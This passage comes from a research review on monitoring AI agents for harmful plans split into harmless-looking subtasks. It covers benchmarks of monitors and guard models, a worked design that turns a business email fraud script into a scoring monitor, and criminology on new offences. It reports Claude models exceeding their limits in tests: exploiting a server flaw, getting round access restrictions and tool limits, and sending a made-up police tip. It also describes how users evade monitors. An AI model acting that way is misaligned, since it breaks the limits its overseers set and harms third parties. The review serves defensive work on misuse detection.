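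A language model, Claude Opus 5, also decided where the harm began, which set the start of each window. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs, and the timing results leave those runs out. When a model from another company labelled 40 runs independently, it chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action counted as harmful, and the argument about early flags depends on the same question. The refusal copies are based on an older set of labels, and the newer labels moved the start of harm in 294 of the 548 runs the copies came from.

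These experiments did not test the monitors against a user trying hard to evade them. Pramod and colleagues let a model reword stored runs to get past the monitors, and at most 5 of 40 runs went undetected in any version of the test. But the model could not change what the agent had already done. A determined user would choose different subtasks, spread them out or do the most revealing ones by hand.

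The 10% limit is also loose, since a company whose agents handle a million honest jobs a day could get up to 100,000 false alarms a day. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit with the message-by-message, sequential and action-judging monitors on both kinds of attack. In five of the six combinations on Gemma, no threshold could meet the 2% limit, because too many harmless runs had the highest possible score.

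### Guard models on multi-step work

Companies can also use ready-made guard models, whose results vary widely between studies. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, each as a series of plausible steps. They showed four guard models the first step of each task, then progressively more steps. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. Given all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%.

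The largest of those Qwen3Guard models did much better in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, where it flagged 69% of harmful decomposed plans. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Feng and colleagues used the guard's own verdict of safe or unsafe, while Pramod and colleagues lowered the threshold until the guard flagged up to 10% of harmless runs. Pramod and colleagues also showed the guard what the agent did, whereas Feng and colleagues showed it only the task descriptions. The tasks differed too. The low figures in *AgentHazard* are therefore a reason for caution about using a guard without adjustment, but they do not show the best it could do. Feng and colleagues included no harmless tasks, so their study gives no false-positive rate.

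Some of the first steps in *AgentHazard* may have been harmful even though the guards did not flag them. Another language model judged the agents' actions, and for one agent model it found harm after just the first step in 23% to 34% of tasks. However, the judge had been given the harmful objective, which would make an ambiguous step look worse.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 general language models with 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 runs in which agents used tools. The general models did better as a group. Accuracy improved later in a run, when the models could judge what the agent had done and not just which tools it had. A model's skill with structured data, such as the format in which agents write tool calls, best predicted its performance (a correlation of 0.79). Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its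 safety training, was almost unrelated to its performance.

Pramod and colleagues doubt the finding about structured data. They gave their guards the same runs in a simpler layout, with each message separate, and the AUC changed by at most 0.019. They conclude that the guards fail because of what they look for, not because they cannot read the format. Changing the layout is a rather weak test of that, since a guard that reads tool calls badly may do so in either layout. The correlation in *TraceSafe* does not prove a cause either, because models that handle structured data well are often better at other things. *TraceSafe* also covers 12 kinds of risk, including ordinary malfunctions such as invented facts, so its results apply only loosely to harmful plans split into subtasks.

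*PASTABench* (2026) calls for a guard that remembers earlier steps and decides at every new one whether to intervene. It considers two common designs inadequate. Guards that judge each decision independently miss risks that build up over several harmless steps, and guards that judge the whole run after it has ended are too late to intervene.

### Subtasks scattered over several sessions

If a user opens a new session for each subtask, none of these monitors can read the whole sequence. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to reconstruct it. When a request arrives, the system searches a store of past requests for those most likely to serve the same hidden aim, and a general language model then judges the group.

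Ordinary search compares meanings, which is often a poor way to find requests that belong to the same plan. In one example from Liao and colleagues, a user asks about security features on tickets, printing at home, photographs for online listings and resale sites. The questions have little in common except that together they could help someone sell fake concert tickets. The researchers therefore trained a small search model on pairs of requests from the same plan in DecomposedHarm. It found related requests more reliably than models more than 25 times its size.

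The researchers tested the system on reworded requests. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, recall was 50% when the search supplied one earlier request and 77% when it supplied five. Recall was 78% when the researchers skipped the search and supplied five requests known to belong to the same plan, so most of the remaining misses probably came from the judge rather than the search. About 91% of the flags were correct, but that share depends on how much of the test data was harmful.

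Similar requests were a bigger problem for the search than the number of requests. Among 50,000 real user requests, the search model's first result came from the right plan 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when Liao and colleagues added five similar requests from other plans for each one they searched with. In the hardest version of the test, the search models they compared found the right plan for 51% to 62% of harmful requests. A benign counterpart can therefore look harmful to the judge and also lead the search to the wrong plan. Liao and colleagues warn that the system could combine an honest user's unrelated requests into what looks like a harmful plan. It would also require a company to keep and search private conversations.

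*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a kind of monitor memory that uses fewer resources. The monitor reads each request separately, keeps only the most suspicious ones from each user, and judges those together. A user can't push suspicious requests out of memory by flooding the system with harmless ones, as they could if the monitor kept only the most recent requests. But a well-divided plan may contain no request suspicious enough to keep.

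The system also has to know that the requests come from the same user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that removes this requirement by collecting evidence across accounts. In a simulation, it identified misuse up to 31% faster than well-tuned ordinary monitors.

*Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce over many sessions, instead of inferring intent. This is the closest of these ideas to a crime script, because it resembles ticking off the sub-goals the user has achieved. The office agent's user, for example, would have acquired a list of staff, a convincing notice and a form for collecting replies. The honest contractor would have the same three things, so somebody would still have to ask about the purpose.

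### What a crime script would have to improve on

None of these experiments gave a monitor a crime script, so their results are the baseline that a script would have to beat. In some respects that baseline is already high. The sequential monitor flagged 96% of harmful runs within the 10% limit with only a short prompt and the model's existing knowledge of crime, so a script could add at most four percentage points. There is much more room for improvement in timing, in meeting a limit well below 10%, and in detecting plans whose steps are all harmless in themselves.

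Pramod and colleagues gave monitors extra knowledge in a few configurations, with mixed results. Adding a list of harm categories to Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues' plainest prompt lowered recall on Gemma from 94.4% to 93.3% and the best in-window share from 14% to 6%. Giving the guard model Llama Guard 4 a policy list written for the benchmark raised its recall from 83% to 90%. Another prompt asked the monitor to list up to five hypotheses about the user's goal, which is a little like asking which script the user is following. This prompt separated harmful from harmless runs as well as the sequential monitor did, but flagged slightly fewer of the harmful ones within the limit.

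These results show that more text in the prompt can make a monitor worse. They do not predict how well a script would work, because a list of harms names only the ending of a plan, while a script also describes the scenes that lead there. As with the script labels in SCRIPTMIND, the only way to find out whether a script helps is to run the same model on the same cases with and without it.

The monitor without the script should get an equally careful prompt, because small changes in what a monitor reads and rates can have large effects. When Pramod and colleagues changed their plainest prompt to include the agent's messages and ask about the agent's latest action, the monitor's best in-window share on Gemma rose from 14% to 34%. A script tested against the weaker prompt could easily get credit for an improvement that a better prompt would have produced.

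## A worked design: from an email payment fraud script to a monitor

A fair comparison needs a crime script in a form that a monitor can use, and nobody appears to have published one. A good starting point is the business email compromise script that Cisco Talos published in August 2026 for people who plan defences. Turning it into a monitor on paper shows how the parts would fit together and which need hard-to-get data. The design is an illustration that nobody has built or tested, and its probabilities are examples, not measurements.

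### The fraud and its seven steps

In a business email compromise, someone who can make payments receives a message that seems to come from a superior and asks for an urgent transfer. If the victim pays, the offender quickly moves the money on to hide its origin. The FBI linked more than $3 billion of losses in 2025 to complaints about this fraud, according to Skadden's *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams* (2026).

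Cisco Talos' *The Democratisation of Business Email Compromise Fraud* describes the small case behind the script. The treasurer of a community association received an email that appeared to be from the chair, requesting a bank transfer. The treasurer asked for the recipient's details, and the sender promptly supplied them. The sum was normal for the association, but the reason was vague and the tone slightly wrong, so the treasurer phoned the chair, who knew nothing about the request.

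In the first four steps of Talos's script, the offender does research to find a victim, a person to impersonate and a believable reason for a payment. The offender writes a tailored message in step 5 and gets it delivered in step 6, and the victim pays in step 7. Talos argues that AI can do the research and writing so cheaply that small organisations have become worth attacking.

Talos suggests a way to intervene at each point. Defenders can disrupt the research by planting "canary" organisations, which exist only online and attract automated searches. AI companies can look for repeated patterns of research and message-writing at step 5. Email services can slow or block suspicious senders at step 6, which Talos considers the most effective point. At step 7, the victim's organisation can delay payments and require a verified purchase order.

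In a much larger campaign the same month, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August. The attackers registered lookalike web addresses and backed up their payment requests with fake invoices and forwarded conversations. They sent the emails through several outside services, as Smalley reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (2026), and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. Spreading the emails over several services weakens one of Talos's suggestions, which is to limit any single source that sends unusually many.

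Talos presents its script as one that "we can imagine". Borrion and colleagues would call this a potential script, rather than a planned script or a performed one (of a crime that someone committed or attempted). A potential script is good enough for an illustration, but the builder of a real monitor should check each step against case files.

### Scenes as changes of state

The designer first restates each scene as a change in what the user has or what has happened to the victim. The research scene has to produce three results, so it becomes three scenes in the design.

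| Scene | Talos's steps | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | 1–4 | The user has nobody to ask for money | The user has the name and address of someone who can make payments |
| Sender | 1–4 | The user has nobody to impersonate | The user knows whose request the payer would obey |
| Pretext | 1–4 | The user has no reason to ask for money | The user has a believable reason |
| Message | 5 | No request exists | A payment request exists in another person's name |
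| Delivery | 6 | Only the user has the request | The payer has it |
| Payment | 7 | The organisation has the money | The offender controls the money |

The second task is to match subtasks to scenes by what the subtasks achieve. A language model would read each subtask and its result, then decide whether the user now has something from the "after" column that they lacked before. A search of the association's website matches the payer scene if it finds the treasurer's address, but not if it finds nothing. Buying a mailing list that contains the address would also match that scene.

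The last scene is harder to observe because the victim makes the payment. The offender's agent may have only indirect evidence of it, such as the treasurer's reply asking where to send the money.

People can do this kind of matching fairly consistently. In Dehghanniri's experiment with the video of a shop robbery, two raters independently decided which of 40 kinds of step appeared in each of the 21 scripts. They disagreed on 35 of 840 decisions (Cohen's kappa 0.88). Some disagreements arose because one rater inferred a step the script did not state. For example, when a scripter wrote that the robber scared the workers with a gun, one rater also recorded that the robber had brought a weapon. A monitor should keep such inferences separate from what the log contains.

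But those raters knew that every script described the same robbery, whereas a monitor would not be told which offence, if any, the steps belonged to. Judging what a step is for may also be harder than recognising it. In the thesis's experiment on bank card theft, three experts reached only slight agreement on which steps were relevant to improving cash machines or cameras.

### Cutting the script and the task graph at the same grain

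The script and the task graph also have to divide the work at the same level of detail. Borrion and colleagues propose eight principles for human analysts to follow when dividing a crime into stages and steps. The last column of the table gives an example of how breaking each principle could mislead the monitor.

| Principle | What it requires | Possible error in the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Each stage or step leads from one situation to another | A failed search counts as research |
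| Chronology | Steps appear in the order in which they happen | The monitor looks for delivery before a message exists |
| Composition | A stage is broader or longer than its steps | One vague entry covers both writing and sending |
| Cardinality | Each step belongs to only one stage | One subtask counts as evidence for two scenes |
| Categorisation | Each step is in the right stage | Sending counts as research, so nobody pauses it |
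| Completeness | No stage or step is missing | The monitor ignores an email containing bank details |
| Clarity | The situations before and after are clear | A saved draft counts as a delivered message |
| Consistency | The same rule divides similar stages | Finding the payer counts once, finding the sender three times |

If the task graph divides the work into smaller steps than the script does, the monitor can count the same evidence repeatedly. For example, an agent may need five web searches to find one treasurer. If each search were ten times as common in fraud as in honest work, and the monitor treated the five as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds of fraud by 100,000. The monitor should merge the searches and count the payer scene once, because they produced one result.

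A task graph that is too coarse causes the opposite problem. A subtask called "contact the treasurer about the payment" may include both writing and sending an email. Borrion and colleagues warn that an overly broad step can combine different causal mechanisms, so analysts cannot tell which transition a countermeasure would affect. Similarly, the monitor could not ask a question after the email is drafted but before it is sent. It could use the agent's individual tool calls to divide the subtask.

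If the script omits a step, the monitor can miss a pinch point. In the community association case, the supposed chair sent the bank details only after the treasurer asked for them. This exchange is a good place to intervene, but the monitor would not check for it if the script ended with the first email. Such gaps are likely when one person writes the script. In Dehghanniri's experiment, 19 of the 40 kinds of step appeared in only one of the 21 scripts, and just five appeared in more than half. Several analysts should therefore write scripts separately and combine them.

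A step can also be missing from the log because the user did it by hand. Borrion and colleagues advise analysts to mark steps they know occur, even if they don't know the details. The design should likewise mark scenes that can happen outside the log, so that the monitor does not treat their absence as evidence of innocence.

Misfiling a step leads to the wrong response. If the monitor files the email to the treasurer under research, it may only record the event while the request reaches the victim. It may also delay a harmless email if it files an honest question about membership fees under delivery.

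The chronology principle should be applied carefully, because the offender may write a template before choosing any victims. The monitor should require only the order the fraud depends on, such as having a message before delivering it. Borrion and colleagues allow for repeated steps, but they developed the principles with a simple sequence by one offender in mind. They give no rule for deciding which steps together make a stage, and they have not yet tested the principles systematically.

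### Requiring links between scenes

An office agent could match the first five scenes in an ordinary week. It might find a charity treasurer's address for a donation letter, research a chief executive before an interview, read about a building project, and write and send a payment reminder for a manager. These jobs are unrelated, so the third part of the design counts scenes together only when something specific connects them.

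In the fraud, the message goes to the payer identified in the research, uses the sender's name and the pretext, and requests a payment using the bank details. Where the task graph does not record these connections, the monitor would have to look for rare details that the subtasks share, such as an account number.

The monitor should then keep a running score for each linked group. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the side task, while one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it. The experiment concerned software sabotage, so it supports only the general idea of adding up evidence over time.

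### Scoring the match

The fourth part of the design turns the matched scenes into a probability. It starts from the prior odds, which are the odds that a job is fraudulent before the monitor has seen any evidence. It then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio (LR) of each matched scene:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose one job in 100,000 is a payment fraud, so the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000. The monitor matches four scenes (payer, sender, pretext and message), each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they multiply the odds by 10⁴ = 10,000, which raises them to 1 to 10. The probability of fraud is then 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

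The agent now tries to send the request to the payer without any sign that the named sender has approved it. This is the design's pinch point, and its likelihood ratio is 50. The odds rise from 1:10 to 5:1, and the probability rises to 5/6, or about 83%.

The same result is easier to see in a million jobs, ten of them fraudulent. If every fraud contains all four scenes and each scene appears in one honest job in ten, about 100 honest jobs contain all four by chance, so 10 of the 110 matching jobs are frauds. If one in 50 of those honest jobs also reaches the pinch point, two remain, and 10 of the 12 remaining jobs are frauds.

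The result depends heavily on the prior, which a company may know only roughly.

| Share of jobs that are fraudulent | After four scenes | After the pinch point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 33% |

The likelihood ratios would also be uncertain, because a company can count how often a scene occurs in its honest jobs but may know of only a few frauds. If each of the four ratios were 5 instead of 10, their product would be 625 instead of 10,000, and the probability of fraud after the pinch point would fall from 83% to about 24%.

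Talos's canary organisations could provide a more reliable sign. Contacting one is weak evidence on its own, because an honest sales agent looking for customers may find it too. The Atlanta Fed's *Fighting Discipline with Discipline* (2019) compares the steps of large-scale fraud to a salesperson's, from prospecting to closing. But a payment request in the name of the canary's invented chair has almost no innocent explanation, since no real chair could have approved it.

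### When the signs occur together

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. An honest job that contains the payer scene would have to be no more likely than other honest jobs to contain the sender scene. This is implausible, because anyone preparing to approach an organisation, such as a fundraiser or a journalist, tends to find out who runs it, who handles its money and what it is working on.

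Suppose again that one honest job in ten contains the payer scene, but that half of those jobs also contain the sender scene, half of the jobs with both also contain the pretext, and half of the jobs with all three also contain the message. All four then occur in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25% of honest jobs, or one in 80. The four signs together have a likelihood ratio of 80, although each on its own is still ten times as common in fraud as in honest jobs.

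| Honest jobs out of a million | With all four scenes | Also at the pinch point | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs are independent | 100 | 2 | 83% |
| Signs often occur together | 12,500 | 250 | 4% |

A monitor that multiplied the separate ratios would report 83% when the true figure was 4%. It can avoid this error by counting how many honest jobs contain the whole linked group and using a single ratio for that group. This needs much more data, because combinations are rarer than single scenes. A company with little data could treat all the research as one sign, which discards some evidence but is much less likely to exaggerate it.

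### Ten frauds in a million jobs

At a false-positive rate of 10%, a million jobs with ten frauds would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught all ten frauds, only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in a million jobs | False alarms for each fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
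| 0.001% | 10 | 1 |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well a system can detect intrusions. Erbacher found only slight improvement in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). Most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred, and a few reached one in a thousand. A company running a million harmless jobs would get about 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 1,000 at the second.

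Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in reality but not in a benchmark, so their 10% limit is better suited to comparing monitors than to deciding whose work to stop.

### A response for each scene

The fifth part of the design is to choose a response that suits both the scene and the strength of the evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when attackers on a computer network are rare, responding to every signal is expensive, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its signals. It proposes policies that use waiting times. For AI agents, the responses could become stricter as the fraud progresses.

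| What the monitor has matched | Response | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Linked research scenes | Keep watching | None |
| A payment request in another person's name | Ask who authorised it | A short question |
| An attempt to deliver it without authorisation | Hold the email until someone confirms it | A delay |
| A failed confirmation, followed by another attempt | Stop the job and have a person review it | Serious, so it should be rare |

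The delivery scene is the best place for a pause, because the payer has not yet seen the request and the agent may be unable to recall the email once it is sent. With the correlated signs, 260 jobs in a million would reach this point, ten of them fraudulent. Holding all 260 emails would delay 25 honest jobs for each fraudulent one. If each delay cost an honest user $20 and stopping a fraud saved $1,000 on average, the delays would cost $5,000 and save $10,000, but closing all 260 accounts would be much harder to justify.

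The confirmation has to come from someone other than the user, because the user could lie. Cisco Talos advises people to call a number they already know instead of one from the suspicious email. The company that runs the agent could similarly contact the named sender using details from its own customer records or the organisation's official website.

An offender can avoid the pause by copying the message into an ordinary email account. The monitor would still have the research and the draft, but another company would hold the stronger evidence from the pinch point, so Talos's measures for email services and payment departments would still be necessary.

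### An authorised phishing test

Some legitimate work would match nearly every scene in the script. Companies hire security testers to find out whether staff would obey a fake payment request. The tester's agent finds an accounts clerk, picks an executive to impersonate, chooses a pretext and sends the message. The links between scenes are the same as in a fraud, because the clerk found during research receives a request in the executive's name.

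These tests would also lower the probability that a flagged job was a fraud, which was 83% in the earlier calculation. Suppose the million jobs include 50 authorised tests, all of which match the four scenes and the pinch point. Even if the signs are independent in the other honest jobs, the monitor would flag ten frauds, 50 tests and two other honest jobs, and the probability would fall to 16%.

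The user's explanation does not help much, because an offender can also claim to be running a test. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined such claims. It divided romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft into series of 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other gave an innocent one, such as research for a security presentation.

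The 14 language models gave more help when the purpose sounded innocent, so a monitor should not lower its score just because the user mentions security work. Of all responses, 88.5% were in the lowest two of six levels for how readily an offender could use them. The study tested text answers, so it does not show how much an agent with tools would do.

As with other security testing, the client's approval separates the test from a crime. The company's security manager could confirm it through a known contact. Suppose 49 of the 50 testers get this confirmation and nobody else does. The unconfirmed jobs are then ten frauds, one test and two other honest jobs, so about 77% of them are fraudulent. The check depends on contacting someone who has authority, because an offender could name an accomplice.

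The payment scene can also help distinguish a test from real fraud, because a tester only needs to know whether the clerk would have paid and doesn't need the request to point to a working account they control. But the monitor may have to decide before any account details appear, as in the community association case.

### A new supplier

Adding a supplier to a company's payment system is more common than a phishing test and can look just as much like payment fraud. An employee might ask an agent to find out who in accounts handles new suppliers, write to that person in a manager's name, attach the first invoice and send the request. The agent has then found a payer, a sender and a reason to pay, and has sent a message in that sender's name.

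The attached documents do not distinguish this job from fraud. In the campaign Microsoft described, the attackers included an invoice and a forwarded email conversation, supposedly between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow. The names, amount and invoice number may match because the offender invented them all.

A link to genuine work is not enough either. Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how the town of Surfside Beach, South Carolina, lost $545,000 on a real, routine infrastructure project. An email from a lookalike address gave the town false payment instructions, telling it to pay by electronic transfer instead of by cheque.

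The sender's address is better evidence because honest employees usually write from their own accounts, but Cisco Talos points out that offenders sometimes break into the real sender's account. The table compares the links in a fraud with those in the two kinds of honest work.

| Link | Payment fraud | Authorised phishing test | New supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researched payer receives the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
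| An invoice supports the request | Sometimes, but it is fake | Sometimes, but it is fake | Yes |
| The request concerns a real project | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| The request comes from the named sender's own account | Only if the offender has broken in | Usually not | Usually |
| Someone with authority confirms it through a known contact | No | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier confirms the bank account through a known contact | No | Not applicable | Yes |

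The first three links show that the subtasks belong together, but they do little to show whether the job is honest. The two confirmations at the bottom are much more useful for that, and both require information from outside the agent's log. A monitor could use a purchase order in the buyer's records as further evidence, but in a case like Surfside Beach the order may be genuine, so someone still has to check the account.

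### A fair test of the script

To test whether the script helps, researchers could run one model on the same logs with three different prompts. The first would be a carefully written basic prompt. The second would add the script and the matching procedure, and the third would instead add an irrelevant text of the same length. If the model did better with the script than with either of the other prompts, extra text alone could not explain the improvement. A fourth prompt with the scenes but no rule about links would show whether the links matter.

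The harmful cases in the test should include tracks that the script's writers have not seen. For example, they could write the script from cases like the fake chair and the treasurer, and the test could add cases with changed payment instructions and fake suppliers. If the script helped only with the familiar track, it would be little better than a list of known sequences. Better detection on the unseen tracks as well would support the idea that sub-goals remain recognisable when the methods change.

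Researchers should also test the monitor on different offences, such as the romance scams and identity theft that Mai and colleagues studied. An email fraud script would not be expected to describe these offences, but it might make the model worse at noticing them. Mai and colleagues' fixed prompts could be a starting point for the harmful cases but not for the honest ones, because both the openly criminal and the innocent-sounding versions ask for help with a crime.

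The honest cases should include many phishing tests, new suppliers and sales campaigns, and the false-positive rate should be reported separately for each. Ordinary office work is so different from fraud that a monitor could do well on it and still flag nearly every security tester. Some testers and suppliers should have a confirmation that the monitor can check, and some fraudsters should have a false one.

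Researchers should compare all the versions at the same false-positive rate, because a script could raise recall just by making the model flag more jobs. They should set each threshold in advance on separate honest jobs, as Pramod and colleagues did in their second test. Reporting recall at several false-positive rates, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%, would show whether the script still helped when fewer false alarms were allowed.

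The proportion of correct flags in the test would be a poor guide to everyday use, where fraud is much rarer. If half the test cases were fraudulent and the monitor had 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, about 90% of its flags would be correct. With ten frauds in a million jobs, only about 0.01% would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring how rare attacks are among the common pitfalls in the field, and also recommends comparing new methods with simpler ones.

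Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires a large test. If a monitor raised no false alarms in 10,000 honest jobs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 false alarms in a million jobs. Small differences in recall are also hard to measure. With 100 frauds in the test, a rise from 80% to 85% is only five more detections, which could easily be due to chance.

Running the monitor on real users' work could not replace the labelled cases, because nobody would know how many frauds it had missed. Similarly, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure what share of its own agents' misbehaviour its monitor misses in varied real-world activity. Kim and colleagues could count missed phone scams because police had already identified the calls. A test of the email fraud script would need cases with equally certain labels, including some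 where the user did part of the work outside the agent's log.

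## Plans that no existing script describes

Investigators can supply labelled cases of email payment fraud because the fraud is familiar. A newly invented offence has no such cases, and a monitor that works from crime scripts has nothing to compare it with. How serious this is depends on what is new about the plan.

| What is new | Example | What older scripts still cover |
|---|---|---|
| A method within a known scene | Thieves reprogram a car's electronics instead of stealing the key | The sub-goal of every scene |
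| The order or combination of scenes | Joyriders provoke a police chase before leaving the car | Most of the scenes |
| An offence joined from older ones | Thieves use stolen cards to cash stolen cheques | Each part, but not what the parts achieve together |
| A harm with no criminal precedent | An AI agent gets round a website's restrictions during a test | A single step at most |

### New methods and added scenes

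A new way of reaching a known sub-goal, which Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan would call an "equifinal action", causes the least trouble, as long as the script words the sub-goal broadly enough. For example, the Canadian networks that obtained cars through finance fraud would have matched a scene called "gets the car" but not one called "breaks into the car".

Offenders also extend scenes and add new ones, which Cornish calls script elaboration. In his British examples, some joyriders started burning the cars they had stolen. They may have borrowed the idea from armed robbers and terrorists, who burn cars to destroy evidence, but joyriders may have done it more for the excitement. Others gave driving displays to invited audiences on housing estates, or provoked the police into chasing them. In a 1993 case, offenders used a radio scanner to locate police vehicles and rammed several in turn. Cornish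 thinks they had probably bought the scanner to avoid the police during other crimes.

A monitor using the ordinary joyriding script would still have recognised the theft in all these cases, because the early scenes had not changed. But it would have predicted that the thieves would abandon the car, and might have chosen a response far too mild for people who were about to ram the police. An added scene near the end of a script therefore impairs the choice of response more than it impairs detection.

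### A fraud assembled from older crimes

New offences can also form when offenders link scripts that used to be separate. Cornish calls this concatenation and describes several ways it happens. Joyriders may pass a petrol station, rob it on impulse and later make the robbery part of their routine. People in a stolen car may need fuel and drive off without paying for it. In the 1980s, some people who had learned to use the telephone system secretly and for free used that skill to break into computer networks.

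Tremblay (1986), in *Designing Crime*, studied a short-lived fraud in Montreal and Toronto that depended on such links. In February 1978, a Canadian bank introduced a cheque guarantee programme. Over two years, the bank expanded it to let any credit card holder, customer or not, cash cheques for up to $500 a day. Offenders took a stolen card and some cheques, which they had stolen or obtained by opening an account under false pretences. They visited as many branches as they could as quickly as possible, working in cities because the branches were close together. The wave of fraud ended when the bank cut the limit to $100 in May 1981.

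Thieves were already stealing cards and cheques, opening false accounts and selling stolen goods through fences. The bank's guarantee was new, and it made a stolen card and a stolen cheque more valuable together than separately.

A monitor with only the older scripts would have found several partial matches. A script for card fraud would have included the stolen card, but the offender in that script uses it to buy goods. A script for bad cheques would have fitted better, but it had no step in which the offender used a card to assure the cashier that the bank would honour the cheque. Each cashier saw somebody with a card cash a cheque within the limit. Someone could detect the fraud only by combining the branches' records quickly enough to notice that one card was being used all over the city.

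The monitor could detect such offences by allowing links between scenes from different scripts. If a subtask that matches "obtains somebody else's card" produces something used by one that matches "passes a cheque", the link is suspicious even though no script contains both scenes. But 100 scripts form 4,950 pairs, and honest work could match any of them by accident.

The bank did not need to recognise the offenders. Lowering the limit from $500 to $100 cut the most that visits to ten branches could bring in from $5,000 to $1,000, for the same travel and much the same risk. The change also inconvenienced honest customers, since anyone who needed $300 in cash had to get it another way. The main evidence that the lower limit ended the wave is that the two coincided, but the explanation is plausible because the fraud depended so heavily on the guarantee.

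### Harm without a criminal plan

Joyriders and cheque thieves at least intend to commit an offence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which there was no criminal design to match. Its Claude models took four kinds of unintended action on the web:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
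- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one model sent a made-up tip to the police.

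A crime script is organised around what the offender wants, and here nobody had set out to rob a website or deceive the police. A script for computer intrusion might have matched the commands on the server, because intruders run the same ones. The monitor would then have looked for stolen data or a hidden account, but an agent that is only trying to finish a task has no reason to steal data or create a hidden account. Using a link shortener doesn't match any crime, since people use them every day to shorten long addresses.

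Two of the four kinds of action consist of getting round a limit. A monitor could look for this without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve, just as it could look for a payment split to avoid a manager's approval. But it would have to distinguish prohibitions from ordinary obstacles, which agents constantly get round in honest work, for example by reading a public document elsewhere when a website is down.

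### Scripts and improvisation

These cases raise the question of whether a script is the right model. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) argue that criminologists borrowed a concept from cognitive science that was unclear and "too narrow" for the way they now use it. The concept suits routines such as eating in a restaurant, but offenders often have to improvise. A crime with ten decision points and three options at each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 variations, and Ekblom and Gill question whether something so variable is still a script or "a field of improvisations".

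They propose separating competence from performance. Competence is the ability to produce suitable actions in a certain class of situations, and a performance is what somebody does on one occasion. A burglar who is good at getting through doors may kick one open and pick the lock of the next. Researchers see only the performances and have to infer the competence from them.

This distinction is a bigger problem for monitors of AI agents than for the police. A burglar has a limited range of skills, so past burglaries are a good guide to the next one. A general language model can write, program, search and negotiate, so a list of what agents have done so far is much less useful for predicting what one could do tomorrow. An agent's tools do set some limits, and a monitor can check which tools it has. For example, an agent without access to a payment system cannot make a payment itself.

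Script researchers accept part of the criticism. Ekblom and Gill themselves say that few of the problems come from Cornish, who described a script as a set of expectations that guides offenders without fixing what they do. They also report the criminologist Benoit Leclerc's defence that a script can reveal an offender's motives and reasons for particular choices. Ekblom and Gill agree, but want scripts to cover more than decisions.

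Ekblom later helped write the eight principles for dividing crimes into stages. These principles keep the script but define each stage by the change it brings about. Borrion and colleagues acknowledge that the principles produce an idealised picture and may not suit research that aims to record a crime as it happened, including mistakes. For crimes where several things happen at once, they suggest parallel columns, such as one for physical actions and another for communication. An agent's tool calls and messages would fit this layout well.

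The objection is strong against a monitor that stores sequences of steps, but weaker against one that stores sub-goals, because there are few sub-goals however many variations there are. Even so, a monitor cannot use these sub-goals to identify the purpose of an offence that nobody has thought of.

### Offences that never reach the files

Even for established offences, scripts give a distorted picture, because they mostly describe offences that came to light.

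Suppose 100 offenders use one method and 100 use another, and the police detect 30 of the first group but three of the second. The police files then contain 33 cases, 91% of which involve the first method. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the second method is a rare exception and leave it out of the script. A monitor built from that script would mostly catch offenders who use the first method, and if the next version of the script were based on those cases, the bias would grow.

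Cornish recommends asking offenders about failed attempts, abandoned crimes and changes of plan. This gives a fuller picture, but only of offenders whom researchers can find. Victims' records can provide evidence about the others. The most important data in Tremblay's study came from the defrauded banks, which he reached by observing the work of a specialised economic crime unit. A bank can record a loss even if nobody catches the offender, but it still has to recognise the loss as fraud.

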